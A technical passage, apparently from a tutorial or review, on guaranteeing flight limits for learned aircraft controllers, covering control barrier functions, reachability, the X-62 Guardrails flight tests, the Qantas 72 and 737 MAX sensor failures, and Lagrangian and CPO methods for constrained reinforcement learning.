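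α determines how early and how hard the aircraft pulls up. With α = 1 in both steps, the same 40 m/s descent can continue to 80 metres, but the pull-up peaks at 14.7 m/s², a load factor of about 2.5g, which leaves no margin for an aircraft with a 2.5g limit.

Fighter pilots want an automatic pull-up to be late and hard, because an early one interrupts low-level flying. The F-16 has carried an automatic ground collision avoidance system since 2014, and the system had saved eight pilots by 2019. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (Altunkaya and Özkol, 2025) presents an alternative built around a second-order barrier like the one above. The barrier's coefficients change with pitch angle, bank angle and airspeed, so that the recovery starts as late as possible and uses the full permitted command. Other barriers keep the angle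 of attack, load factor and bank angle within limits during the recovery.

In a nonlinear simulation of an F-16 with five control surfaces, each limited in how far and how fast it could move, the design kept the aircraft from hitting the ground in 849 of 850 random dives. If the guarantee's assumptions had always held, the aircraft would have avoided the ground in all 850, so at least one assumption must have failed in the remaining dive.

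### Barriers built by hand

The designer first has to express other limits in terms of the state. At a given speed, the load factor rises roughly in proportion to the angle of attack. *Closed-Loop Model-Based Control Barrier Functions with Application to Robust Flight Envelope Protection* (2026) therefore converts a missile's load limits into speed-dependent bounds on its angle of attack. For the upper bound, the designer can start with h = (highest permitted angle) − (present angle). If the controller commands a pitch rate, the first derivative of h contains the command. If it commands an elevator, the command affects the angle of attack mainly through the pitch rate, so the barrier needs the second step.

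Molnar and colleagues found that a mathematically correct barrier can still be useless for an aircraft. Their example was a geofence, a boundary that the aircraft must not cross. The model has seven state variables (three for position, three for orientation, and speed) and three commands (forward acceleration, roll rate and pitch rate), and it assumes negligible angles of attack and sideslip.

They began with a second-order barrier that combined the distance to the fence with the closing speed. Its derivative contained the forward acceleration and the pitch rate but not the roll rate, because rolling changes the bank angle, and the bank angle then makes the aircraft turn. The filter therefore could not use a turn to satisfy the condition. In simulation it slowed the aircraft to a stop in front of the fence, which an aeroplane cannot do in flight.

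Their solution, called backstepping, calculates the turn rate R_s that would be safe and subtracts a penalty when the actual turn rate R differs from it:

```
h_new = h_old − (R_s − R)² / 2μ
```

Since the penalty is never negative, h_new ≤ h_old, so keeping h_new non-negative also enforces the original limit. The derivative of h_new contains the roll rate and the other two commands. With this barrier, the simulated aircraft avoided another aircraft and then turned to fly alongside the geofence.

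That scenario had three limits, one for the other aircraft and two for the sections of fence. Molnar and colleagues merged them with a smooth formula that approximates the smallest of the three margins. The formula never overestimates the smallest margin, but with their settings it can underestimate it by up to 157 metres, so the aircraft may keep further away than it needs to. They note that nobody has found general conditions under which a merged barrier is still valid. Two limits that can each be met alone may require opposite commands.

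Finally, Molnar and colleagues placed the filter after a neural controller that had learned to fly by reinforcement learning. They tested it in a more detailed simulation of the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16. The simulation was based on flight data, but the filter still used the seven-variable model. The test covered one scenario, in which the aircraft avoided colliding with another aircraft. The guarantee assumes that the aircraft can carry out any command, however large. The researchers tuned the filter by hand to stay within the simulation's limits on angle of attack, load factor and control movements.

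### Computing the safe set

Reachability analysis calculates which states are safe, so the designer doesn't have to guess a formula for h. For the altitude floor, the calculation can be done by hand. If the strongest available upward acceleration is A, stopping a descent at speed |w| takes w²/2A metres. The largest safe set therefore contains the states with d ≥ w²/2A when the aircraft is descending, and d ≥ 0 otherwise. With A = 14.7 m/s², a descent at 40 m/s needs 54 metres and one at 80 m/s needs about 217.

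This shows a mistake in the hand-built barrier. When the aircraft is 160 metres above the floor and descending at 80 m/s, w + 0.5d is zero, so the barrier counts the state as safe even though the aircraft can no longer avoid the floor. The barrier is valid only if descent speed is limited or the aircraft can accelerate upward much harder.

For realistic models, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability does the same calculation numerically. It starts from the states that break a limit and works backwards in time, adding every state from which no available command can keep the aircraft within the limits. The remaining states form the largest safe set. The standard method stores a value at every point of a grid over all the state variables. With 100 points per variable, three variables need a million values and eight need 10¹⁶. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) conclude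 that this makes the method impractical for systems with many variables.

A method that takes less computation is to choose one escape manoeuvre in advance, such as a level turn. The software simulates this manoeuvre from the current state and sets h to the smallest margin along the way. If that margin is positive and the manoeuvre ends in a state where the aircraft can stay safe indefinitely, the current state is safe. The resulting safe set is usually smaller than the largest one because it may exclude states that a better manoeuvre could save. However, the method accounts for the command limits from the start.

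The usual barrier condition would also need the slopes of this h, which means calculating how the whole simulated manoeuvre changes with each state variable. Guardrails, the system that Singletary and colleagues built, avoids this by blending two commands:

```
u = (1 − λ)·u_pilot + λ·u_escape,   where λ = e^(−βh)
```

Far from the boundary, h is large, λ is close to zero and the pilot flies normally. At the boundary, λ is 1 and the aircraft follows only the escape manoeuvre. The positive number β sets how close the aircraft must be to the boundary before the blending becomes noticeable.

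Singletary and colleagues tested Guardrails on the real X-62 VISTA in September 2024, with a human pilot who deliberately tried to break the limits. They believe this test was the first use of barrier-based control on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft. Their model treats the aircraft as a point with eight state variables and zero angle of attack, and assumes that roll rate and load factor follow their commands with a simple lag. The escape manoeuvre was a level 180-degree turn.

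In one test, the pilot tried to climb through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then descend through a floor of 18,700 feet, but the aircraft crossed neither. In another, the pilot tried repeatedly for ten minutes to cross a geofence and the altitude floor, again without success. The aircraft oscillated mildly when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, and Guardrails began to intervene relatively far from the floor.

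The load-factor limit was less exact. In the model, the load factor never overshoots its command, so Singletary and colleagues clipped the command to between 0.2g and 4g. The real aircraft's response was more complicated, and the measured load factor went past these limits by fractions of a g even though the command stayed within them. They still count all 14 test points as successes. They suggest either clipping the command to a slightly narrower range or using a barrier with a better model of the actuators. They also propose limits on angle of attack and pitch, because the aircraft lost speed rapidly in some tests.

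### Learned barriers and what engineers must prove

A computer can also search for h. Ames and colleagues describe a search among polynomials that produces a proof along with the barrier. A sum of squares is never negative, so if the computer can write certain combinations of h, the limits and the dynamics as sums of squares, the barrier is valid everywhere. The method requires a polynomial model, and researchers have used it for lane keeping and cruise control in cars.

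Neural networks can represent a much wider range of functions, but training them provides no such proof. In *Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers*, Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026) avoid part of the problem by learning only α. The designer supplies a valid barrier h. One network computes the raw command, another computes a state-dependent α, and both train together with an enforcement layer in place. At the boundary of the safe set, h is zero, so αh is zero whatever the second network outputs, and the aircraft still cannot leave the set. This holds as long as every state has an available command that satisfies the learned condition.

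Learning α improved performance in a simple test, in which a point had to move past three obstacles to a goal. The score measured how far the point's commands departed from those of a controller that ignored the obstacles, so lower was better. A standard filter averaged 1,095 with α fixed at 0.1, a setting so cautious that the point never reached the goal, and 379 with α fixed at 10. The jointly trained networks reduced the score to 226, although it varied considerably between training runs. None of these methods broke a limit.

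Zhao and colleagues also trained a controller for Molnar and colleagues' seven-variable aircraft model. The controller crossed no geofence in simulation, but this was an easier test because the network learned to imitate velocity commands that a safety filter had already corrected.

When a network learns h itself, engineers have to prove two things about it:

- Every state with h ≥ 0 meets the aircraft's limits.
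- From every such state, at least one available command satisfies the barrier condition.

If the first statement is false, the controller may keep the aircraft inside a set that contains stalled states. If the second is false, the aircraft can reach a state that is safe according to h but from which no command can keep it in the safe set. A small average training error does not prove either statement. Errors near the boundary matter most, because the enforcement layer moves forbidden commands to the point where the condition only just holds. Chung and Kousik suggest adding a small margin there unless engineers have verified the learned function.

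Their own method searches for states that violate either requirement, confirms each suspected violation with an exact calculation, and retrains the network on the confirmed ones. Once the search finds no more, a solver checks the whole range of states. To show that a suitable command always exists, the method uses another network to propose one for each state, and the solver checks that the proposed command keeps the aircraft in the set.

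An earlier method also retrained the network on false alarms, which shrank the safe set unnecessarily. Chung and Kousik excluded false alarms, which made the verified safe sets more than three times as large. They achieved this only for double integrators, the type of model used in the altitude example, with a network with one hidden layer of 64 neurons.

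## When does a guarantee by construction fail?

Together, the enforcement layer and the barrier condition give a guarantee with an "if" in it. An aircraft that starts in its safe set stays there if:

- the limit in the software is the one the aircraft needs
- the measurements are true
- the model correctly predicts how the aircraft responds
- at least one available command always satisfies the condition
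- the computer finds that command quickly and exactly enough.

None of these depends on the network's weights, so better training cannot make them true.

### The wrong limit

A guarantee by construction can fail when the specification is wrong, and checking the code against that specification cannot reveal the error. For example, if a clean wing stalls at 16 degrees, engineers might set the highest permitted angle of attack at 15. If ice then lowers the stalling angle to 12 degrees, the safety layer still permits 14, so the aircraft can stall without violating any constraint. The A320 at Warsaw had a similar problem, because its software correctly applied a rule that did not suit a wet runway.

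### False measurements: Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet between Singapore and Perth when its flight control computers suddenly pitched it nose-down. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 of them seriously. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's report, *In-flight upset* (2011), traces the dive to false angle-of-attack data and ordinary, deterministic protection software.

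The aircraft had three units supplying air data, each with its own angle-of-attack reading. For most measurements the computers used the middle of the three values, which makes one wild value harmless. Angle of attack needed a different rule. Sensor 1 was on the left of the fuselage and sensors 2 and 3 were close together on the right, so in a sideslip the two on the right could agree with each other and both be wrong. The computers therefore used the average of sensors 1 and 2, and compared all three only to catch faults:

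- If sensor 1 or 2 strayed too far from the middle value, the computers ignored the new readings for 1.2 seconds and used the last good value.
- If a sensor's reading stayed wrong for more than one second, they rejected the unit supplying it for the rest of the flight.
- When the 1.2 seconds ended, they accepted the next average of sensors 1 and 2 without comparing it with the middle value.

Unit 1 had begun to send brief false spikes. One spike started the 1.2-second wait but was too short for the computers to reject the unit, and another was present when the wait ended. The computers then averaged the false reading of 50.6 degrees with a correct reading of 2.3 degrees and got about 26 degrees.

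Two protections responded, one adding 4 degrees of nose-down elevator to prevent a stall and the other adding 6 degrees to counter a tendency to pitch up at high speed. For about 1.8 seconds, the pilots' sidesticks had no effect on pitch. The aircraft lost 690 feet, and a weaker pitch-down followed less than three minutes later. A larger error would have done less harm, because above 30 degrees the software would have left normal law, which would have switched off the stall protection.

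Redundancy did not help, because the flaw was in the specification. Separate teams had written the software for each computer's two channels, but both teams worked from the same specification, so both channels accepted the false value. Airbus had introduced the flaw in 1991–92 while redesigning the algorithm to fix a problem found in flight tests. The ATSB knew of no other such pitch-down in over 28 million flight hours, a rate within the certification guidance for a "hazardous" failure. Airbus has since redesigned the algorithm.

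A neural controller with a barrier-based layer could fail in the same way. If h is the highest permitted angle of attack minus the measured one, and the limit is 15 degrees, the false reading changes h from 12.7 to −11. With α = 0.5, the barrier condition then requires the angle of attack to fall by at least 5.5 degrees per second. The layer would push a safely flying aircraft into a dive because it applies the same correction that brings an aircraft back within the limit after a gust.

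Faulty readings have to be caught before they reach the layer. The ATSB suggests that limits on how fast each reading may change, range checks, or a comparison between angle of attack and pitch could have prevented the accident or reduced its effect. It also concludes that engineers would probably have found the flaw if they had systematically examined every type of input in each mode of the algorithm, and especially in the transitions between modes.

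### MCAS: one sensor and no limit on the total

False angle-of-attack data also led Boeing's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to push down the noses of two 737 MAX airliners, which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. According to the FAA (2020), the purpose of MCAS was to make the control column feel heavier at high angles of attack, as regulations require. It was not meant to enforce a flight limit.

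The A330 had an elaborate check that failed in a rare case, whereas MCAS relied on a single sensor. When that sensor read too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the large surface at the tail that sets the aircraft's pitch trim. Each activation could move it by at most 2.5 degrees from its current position. If the pilots trimmed the nose back up and released the switch, MCAS reset and could activate again five seconds later. Repeated activations could add up to more than the elevator could counter because the limit applied to each activation rather than to the total, as with the cap on the simulated Citation's control movements.

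Unlike the Qantas pilots, who briefly lost control of pitch, the 737 pilots could override MCAS or switch off the electric trim. Boeing's safety assessment relied on them doing so promptly. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* explains that Boeing's simulator tests moved the stabiliser without simulating a sensor fault. The test pilots therefore did not face the stall warning and the conflicting airspeed and altitude readings that the fault caused in the accidents. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS activated more than 20 times in six minutes before the crew lost control. A different crew had faced the same fault on that aircraft's previous flight, switched off the electric trim and landed safely.

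The revised MCAS compares the readings from two sensors and does not activate if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It activates only once for each period of high angle of attack and stops while the elevator can still control the aircraft.

### No available command satisfies the condition

In the altitude-floor example, the condition was u ≥ −w − 0.25d, where d is the height above the floor, w the vertical speed and u the upward acceleration. For an aircraft 100 metres above the floor and descending at 40 m/s, the condition requires an upward acceleration of at least 40 − 25 = 15 m/s². If the aircraft can manage only 10 m/s², the condition is infeasible, even though a full pull-up would stop the descent in 40²/(2 × 10) = 80 metres, 20 metres above the floor.

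The hand-built barrier can also classify an unsafe state as safe, as it did at 160 metres and 80 m/s, where the aircraft could no longer be saved.

A barrier built on stopping distance repairs both errors. If A is the strongest available upward acceleration, then during a descent

```
h = d − w²/2A
```

is the height that would remain after a full pull-up. The height shrinks at a rate of |w|, while the stopping distance shrinks at |w|u/A, so dh/dt = |w|(u/A − 1). Putting this into the barrier condition gives

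```
u ≥ A · (1 − αh/|w|)
```

As long as h is non-negative, the right-hand side never exceeds A, so the aircraft can comply. At 100 metres and 40 m/s, h is 20, and with α = 0.5 the required acceleration is 7.5 m/s². At 160 metres and 80 m/s, h is −160, which correctly marks the state as unsafe. However, an aircraft that reaches h = 0 during a descent must pull up at the maximum acceleration A until it stops descending, with no extra acceleration in reserve.

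This repair is easy because the example has only two state variables and one command. Kushwaha and Biron list feasibility under hard barrier filters as an open problem, along with deadlock, in which a system obeys all its limits but never reaches its goal.

### Model error and gusts

The stopping distance of 80 metres assumes still air and a pull-up of exactly 10 m/s². Suppose gusts can accelerate the aircraft downward at up to 2 m/s². In the worst case, the descent then slows at only 8 m/s², and stopping takes 100 metres. An aircraft 90 metres above the floor would satisfy the original barrier but could still descend below the floor.

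A robust barrier condition allows for the worst disturbance that the designer expects. If disturbances can change the state's rate of change by at most D, the condition becomes

```
∇h·f(x) + ∇h·g(x)u − ‖∇h‖·D ≥ −αh
```

The extra term is the maximum rate at which such a disturbance could reduce h. The designer also has to shrink the safe set so that this stricter condition remains feasible. In the example, replacing A with 8 in the stopping distance does this.

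Other errors need their own margins. If the measured height could be wrong by 5 metres and the vertical speed by 2 m/s, the required height at a measured 40 m/s rises from 100 to about 115 metres. If the pull-up takes effect half a second late, the aircraft loses roughly another 20 metres.

These margins apply on calm days too. The allowance for gusts is 20 metres at a descent rate of 40 m/s and 80 metres at 80 m/s. Adding up the worst cases for gusts, sensors and delays guards against a combination that may almost never occur, and it can rule out useful manoeuvres such as a steep approach. If D is as large as the pull-up, no descent is safe. A disturbance observer can recover some of the lost performance by estimating the disturbance in flight from the difference between predicted and measured motion. The margin then has to cover only the error in that estimate.

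Without a margin, a small model error usually causes a small violation. If dh/dt is at most ε lower than the model predicts and the aircraft starts inside the set, h can't fall below −ε/α. For an angle-of-attack barrier with α = 0.5, an error of 1 degree per second could take the aircraft up to 2 degrees past the limit. The overshoots of the load-factor limit in the X-62 tests were also small. But this bound holds only while the aircraft can carry out the required commands, and a large enough error can make them infeasible.

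### Sampling and arithmetic

The barrier proof assumes that the command changes continuously, but a real computer calculates a command, holds it for a fraction of a second, and then calculates the next.

Suppose the aircraft is flying level one metre above the floor. Its vertical speed is zero, so h is not falling and the stopping-distance condition does not limit the command. If the network commands a downward acceleration of 10 m/s² and the computer holds it for half a second, the aircraft will be 25 centimetres below the floor and descending at 5 m/s. At 100 updates a second, the aircraft drops only half a millimetre before the next update.

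Designers can add a margin for the most that h could fall between updates. They can also apply the condition to the next sampled state, requiring h at the next update to be at least a fixed fraction of its present value. In the example, however, the next value of h contains u², so the limit on the command is no longer linear and the simple projection no longer applies. This sampled condition also doesn't cover what happens between the two samples.

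Rounding is usually harmless. Near 10 degrees, neighbouring numbers in standard 32-bit arithmetic are about a millionth of a degree apart, a difference too small for any elevator to reproduce. However, a monitor that compares the command with exactly the same limit might raise an alarm over that difference, so it needs a small tolerance.

Division by zero is more serious. In level flight, the command has no immediate effect on the stopping-distance barrier, so the coefficient a in the projection formula is zero. The formula then divides zero by zero, and the computer returns "not a number", or NaN. A network with very large weights can also produce a NaN by overflowing. Comparisons such as "greater than" are false for a NaN, so a clip written as "if the output is above 10, return 10; if below −20, return −20; otherwise return the output" returns the NaN. The guarantee "whatever the weights"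 therefore holds only for weights that give a finite output, unless the programmer handles NaN separately.

An optimisation solver may also run out of time or find no solution, so the software needs a rule for what to do then. Repeating the last command could continue a dive, whereas a full pull-up at 100 metres would have saved the aircraft.

### Slack: turning a hard limit into a soft one

A slack variable lets the solver return an answer even when no command satisfies the limit. It is a number s ≥ 0 that measures how far the command may exceed the limit, and the solver pays for using it:

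```
minimise    ‖u − u_raw‖² + p·s²
subject to  aᵀu ≤ b + s
```

The command's physical range remains a hard constraint because an actuator cannot exceed it. The weight p acts like the penalty weight in a learned constraint, but the solver applies it in flight.

Suppose the network commands an acceleration of −5 m/s², the barrier requires 15 and the aircraft can reach at most 10. The solver returns 5 when p = 1, leaving half the available pull-up unused, and 10 when p is 3 or more.

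Slack can also weaken a limit that the aircraft could have met. If the barrier requires only 7.5, the solver with p = 10 returns about 6.4, because a small violation adds less to the objective than a larger change to the network's command. Even p = 100 gives only 7.4. Replacing p·s² with p·s fixes this if p is large enough. In this example, any p of at least 25 gives exactly 7.5. Alternatively, the solver can first find the smallest possible violation, then choose the command closest to the network's that doesn't exceed it. This enforces the limit fully whenever it is feasible, but requires solving two optimization problems.

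Minimising the present violation may still be a poor way to limit later damage. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) trains one network to estimate the worst future harm that would follow each command, and a second, the filter, to correct commands using that estimate. When no safe command exists, an ideally trained filter approaches the least harmful one as the penalty weight grows. In simulation, a humanoid robot that received a strong push gave up its balance and fell away from a protected area representing a person. In a walking task, the robot achieved a safety rate of 99.95% and kept 97% of the score it had without the filter. But because the filter is a learned approximation, it cannot guarantee safety even when a safe command exists.

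### Limits that conflict

Safety limits may conflict, so that no command satisfies them all even though each is feasible on its own. To clear rising terrain, an aircraft needs more lift, which usually means a higher angle of attack. The maximum lift a wing can produce grows with the square of airspeed, so at 1.2 times its level-flight stalling speed, an aircraft can reach at most 1.44g, which leaves about 4.3 m/s² of upward acceleration. If the terrain barrier requires 8 m/s², no command can satisfy both it and the stall limit.

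Lift falls beyond the stalling angle, so breaking the stall limit would make the climb worse. The stall limit should therefore take priority, and the aircraft should climb as hard as that limit allows.

A conflict between terrain and structural strength is harder to resolve. Suppose the aircraft is fast enough to avoid a stall and needs an upward acceleration of 18 m/s² to clear a ridge, but its 2.5g load limit allows only 14.7. Quadratic slack with equal weights on both limits would settle near 16.4, and the aircraft would overstress its wings and still hit the ridge. A strict priority order avoids this compromise. If terrain comes first, the aircraft pulls about 2.8g and might suffer damage, whereas if the load limit comes first, it stays within its certified strength and hits the ridge.

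Lauber and Rogers's debate over Airbus's firm load limit was about this choice. Boeing's approach leaves the decision to the pilot, but for an aircraft with no pilot, engineers must set the order of priority in advance. They can't derive it from a theorem about the enforcement layer, because it depends on how bad each outcome would be and how far they trust each limit and measurement.

The order in which stall protection and fault rejection act can also depend on the aircraft's state. The ATSB found that the A330's stall protection acts immediately at altitude, but below 500 feet above the ground it waits until the angle of attack has been too high for two seconds. The computers reject an air data unit after one second of false readings, so repeated spikes from a single unit could not have triggered the protection near the ground. The delay also makes the protection respond later to a real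 stall.

### What a learned constraint would share

If engineers train a network with a penalty that starts at 15 degrees, it learns to stay below 15 degrees, even when ice lowers the true limit to 12. A network that has learned to lower the nose at 26 degrees would probably also do so when the sensors wrongly report 26. Training with simulated sensor faults could teach it to take pitch and airspeed into account, but neither Airbus nor the maker of the air-data unit had seen the Qantas fault before, so their engineers might not have included it. The simulator used for training would also still contain model error.

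A purely learned controller would still output a command when no safe one exists. Penalizing violations during training could also make it favor a small violation over a large one. If the simulator reproduces the real update rate and actuator delays, training can adapt the network to them without a separate margin. The designer would still have to prioritize conflicting limits by setting the penalty weights before flight.

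A learned constraint can fail even when the limit is right, the measurements are accurate and a safe command is available, particularly on inputs unlike those in training. The failure may also be harder to repair. On Qantas 72, investigators could attribute 4 of the 10 degrees of elevator to one protection and 6 to another, and trace both to what the software did after 1.2 seconds. Airbus could then change that rule. A network's weights contain no such rule to correct, so engineers would have to retrain the network and check what else had changed.

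## How does a network learn a limit from penalties?

How well a network keeps to a learned constraint depends mainly on the form and weight of the penalty and on which states the training flights visit.

### A fixed penalty

Suppose the task favours a pitch rate of 10 degrees per second, but the limit is 8. Engineers could score each pitch rate q by its squared distance from 10 and add a squared penalty, with weight λ, for any excess over 8. Training then minimises

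```
(q − 10)² + λ · max(0, q − 8)²
```

The minimum is at q = (10 + 8λ)/(1 + λ), which is 9 for λ = 1, 8.18 for λ = 10 and 8.02 for λ = 100. A squared penalty has zero slope at the limit, so no finite weight brings the minimum down to 8. For the same reason, no weight on squared slack fully enforced the limit in the previous section.

A linear penalty, λ · max(0, q − 8), keeps the same slope all the way down to the limit. The minimum is now at 10 − λ/2 for weights below 4, and at 8 for weights of 4 or more. The threshold of 4 is the slope of the task error at the limit, 2 × (10 − 8). In a state where the task error is lowest at 14 degrees per second, the threshold is 12, and a weight of 4 would leave the pitch rate at 12 degrees per second. Engineers can rarely calculate these slopes for a network trained by reinforcement learning, so they have to find a suitable weight by trial and error.

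A penalty weight just below the threshold can give almost no protection. FAITH, the learned safety filter from the previous section, trains on a squared correction cost plus a linear penalty. Zhang and colleagues varied its maximum penalty weight in a simulation where the task pulled a moving point out of its safe region. When the starting position allowed a safe path, the filter kept 100% of runs safe at the full weight, 99.99% at half the weight, and 0.01% at a quarter.

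Very large weights can make training slow or unstable. With the squared penalty and λ = 100, the training objective is 101 times as steeply curved above the limit as below it, so plain gradient descent diverges above the limit unless its step size is under 1/101. At that step size, raising the pitch rate from 0 to 8 takes about 80 updates, whereas with λ = 1 a step size of 0.25 gets there in three. In reinforcement learning, a large weight also magnifies every error in the estimated violations, and the network may learn to do nothing because that is the safest way to avoid penalties.

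*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) describes a simulated four-legged robot that was rewarded for running in a wide circle and penalized for leaving a smaller safe area. With a penalty weight of 1, the robot earned its reward but violated the limit by a large margin. With a weight of 5, it never learned to earn any reward.

### A budget instead of a weight

It is easier to say how much violation is acceptable than to guess the weight that would produce it. A constrained Markov decision process states the problem that way. It consists of the states, the commands, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, and the reward, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, plus a cost c and a budget d. The cost might be 1 at every step when the angle of attack is too high and 0 otherwise. The problem is to find the controller π that

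```
maximises    J_R(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ ]
subject to   J_C(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ cₜ ] ≤ d
```

E stands for the average over all the flights the controller might make, and γ is the discount factor, as before. There can be several costs, each with its own budget.

Lagrangian methods solve this problem by turning the budget back into a penalty whose weight training adjusts. The weight λ, now called a Lagrange multiplier, enters the objective as

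```
L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ · (J_C(π) − d)
```

A common version builds on PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much the controller can change in one update. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The current network flies a batch of simulated flights, and the simulator records the reward and the cost at every step.
2. One critic network estimates future reward from each state and another estimates future cost. The software uses them to calculate how much more reward, A_R, and cost, A_C, each command produced than the controller's average from that state.
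3. The optimiser changes the controller's weights to make commands with a high A_R − λA_C more likely.
4. The software compares the average cost C̄ of the batch with the budget and sets λ to max(0, λ + η(C̄ − d)), where η is a small step size.

The multiplier λ rises while the controller exceeds its budget and falls while it is under budget. In the pitch-rate example, each step adds η(q − 8) to λ. If η = 1 and the network retrained fully after each change, λ would go through 2, 3 and 3.5 towards the threshold weight of 4, without anyone calculating a slope. The pitch rate would go through 9, 8.5 and 8.25 towards 8.

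### Why the multiplier overshoots

Real networks do not retrain fully between updates to the multiplier. Suppose that in each round the network moves only a fifth of the way towards the best pitch rate for the current multiplier. The first pair of columns shows the results.

| Round | λ, standard update | Pitch rate (°/s) | λ, with proportional term | Pitch rate (°/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
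| 1 | 2.0 | 9.8 | 10.0 | 9.0 |
| 3 | 5.3 | 9.0 | 5.5 | 8.3 |
| 6 | 7.1 | 7.8 | 4.2 | 8.0 |
| 9 | 5.9 | 7.3 | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| 16 | 3.0 | 8.1 | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| 19 | 3.4 | 8.2 | 4.0 | 8.0 |

With the standard update, the multiplier λ passes its correct value of 4 by round 3 but keeps rising because the pitch rate is still well over the limit. λ peaks only when the pitch rate has fallen to 8, and by then it is high enough to push the pitch rate far below the limit. λ then falls too far, and the controller exceeds the limit again.

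Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognised this pattern from control engineering. The multiplier is a running total of past violations, which makes the update an integral controller, and poorly tuned integral controllers oscillate in this way. Their remedy is the full PID controller (proportional, integral, derivative) that engineers use in autopilots and thermostats:

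```
λ = max(0, K_P · (present excess) + K_I · (sum of past excesses) + K_D · (rate of change of the excess))
```

The proportional term responds to a violation immediately and fades as the violation shrinks. In the last two columns of the table, which add this term with K_P = 4, the pitch rate approaches 8 without crossing it. The derivative term raises the multiplier when costs start to climb, before they reach the budget, though Stooke and colleagues warn that it may cause instability.

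Published results differ on how much PID helps. The benchmark study *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023) found that it reduced the oscillation and kept controllers out of strongly unsafe regions more often. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference from the standard update, even after considerable tuning. PID gains that suit one task often don't suit another, which could explain why the results differ.

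*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies another technique from control engineering, active disturbance rejection control (ADRC). ADRC treats everything that makes the cost drift, including noise and the network's own changes, as one disturbance. A small formula called an observer estimates this disturbance from recent costs, and the multiplier update cancels it. The method also starts the target at the controller's current cost and lowers it smoothly to the real budget, so a large initial violation doesn't make the multiplier rise sharply.

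In a simulated racing-car task trained with PPO, costs exceeded the budget in 80.9% of training with the standard update, 72.3% with PID and 47.1% with ADRC. The results varied widely between training runs, and the three figures were almost the same with TD3, another learning algorithm (75%, 73% and 71%). ADRC also reduced violations by the finished controllers but did not eliminate them. On a swimming-robot task, the violation rate fell from 28% with PID to 14% with ADRC under PPO, and from 38% to 12% under TRPO, a related algorithm.

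The augmented Lagrangian, an older idea that researchers have recently revived, keeps the multiplier and adds a squared penalty. In the pitch-rate example, training would minimise

```
(q − 10)² + λ(q − 8) + (ρ/2)(q − 8)²
```

and then add ρ(q − 8) to λ. With ρ = 10 and full retraining, the pitch rate goes from 8.33 to 8.06 to 8.01. The squared penalty reacts immediately, and once λ reaches 4 the minimum is exactly 8 whatever the value of ρ. Neither part needs a huge weight. Cheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?*, add that the cost critic is often wrong early in training, which makes the multiplier swing even more. They prove that the squared term smooths the objective near the limit without changing the best controller.

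### Constrained Policy Optimization

In 2017, Achiam and colleagues proposed a method meant to keep every intermediate controller within the budget, at least approximately. A Lagrangian method is expected to meet the budget only at the end of training. The difference would matter if an aircraft had to learn in real flight.

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) chooses each new controller by solving a small optimisation problem. It looks for the highest estimated reward among controllers whose estimated cost is within the budget and which lie inside a trust region, a set of controllers whose commands differ little from the present one's. The trust region is needed because the estimates come from flights of the present controller and are reliable only for similar controllers. CPO approximates the reward and cost by straight lines and calculates a new multiplier at every update, rather than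 keeping a running total that could overshoot. It then shortens the step until the estimated cost fits the budget. If no controller in the trust region meets the budget, the update ignores reward and only reduces cost.

For an exact solution of this problem, Achiam and colleagues prove that

```
J_C(new controller) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γε / (1 − γ)²
```

where δ is the size of the trust region and ε is the largest average change in future cost, over all states, that the new controller's commands could cause. The bound is loose. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the extra term is 1,400ε. At a cost of 1 per violating step, the discounted total can never exceed 100, so the bound says nothing once ε passes about 0.07.

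In experiments, CPO performed far better than the bound suggests. It held the average cost close to the limit on simulated robots, while a Lagrangian method trained alongside it over- and under-corrected. On one task, the Lagrangian controller kept its costs under control until it learned to run, at around the 350th update. Its costs then rose faster than the multiplier could adjust.

CPO did not replace Lagrangian methods, which are simpler to program. Stooke and colleagues cite a comparison in which simple Lagrangian methods did as well as CPO or better. *GUARD* (2023), a benchmark study, found that Lagrangian methods were generally the safest, followed by methods based on CPO. Researchers are still developing CPO. According to *CSPO* (2026), a 2025 successor called C-TRPO builds the constraint into the trust region, which makes updates more cautious near the budget.

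### What the budget guarantees

The theory behind Lagrangian training is sound but idealised. Cirrincione and Fagiolini (2026), in *Learned Lyapunov Certificates for Safe Residual Reinforcement Learning on Euler–Lagrange Systems*, credit Paternain and colleagues with proving that constrained reinforcement learning has no duality gap under mild conditions, so with the right multiplier, the penalised problem has the same best value as the constrained one. To rely on this, an engineer must assume that training finds the best controller for each multiplier, that the network can represent that controller, and that the cost estimates are exact. Even then, the guarantee J_C(π) ≤ d limits only the average cost over flights like those in the simulator.

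Suppose a flight has a cost of 1 if it violates the limit at any point, with no discounting, and the budget for the average cost per flight is 0.01. A controller that violates the limit on 1% of flights meets this budget exactly. It may even be the optimal controller, because staying under the budget earns no extra reward. If a shortcut through the forbidden region saves fuel, maximising reward means taking it on 1% of flights.

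Counting violating steps instead of flights only changes which violations the budget permits. At 100 steps a second, a budget of 0.01 steps per flight allows one flight in 100 to exceed the limit for a single step, or one flight in 10,000 to exceed it for a full second. Both cases give the same average, although the full-second violation could be a stall.

Discounting weakens the limit further. With γ = 0.99 and 100 steps a second, a violation ten seconds from now counts for about 0.00004 of an immediate one, so a dive that leads to it has almost no effect on the objective. Raising γ to 0.999 increases that weight to 0.37, but it also makes the extra term in CPO's bound about 100 times larger for the same δ and ε.

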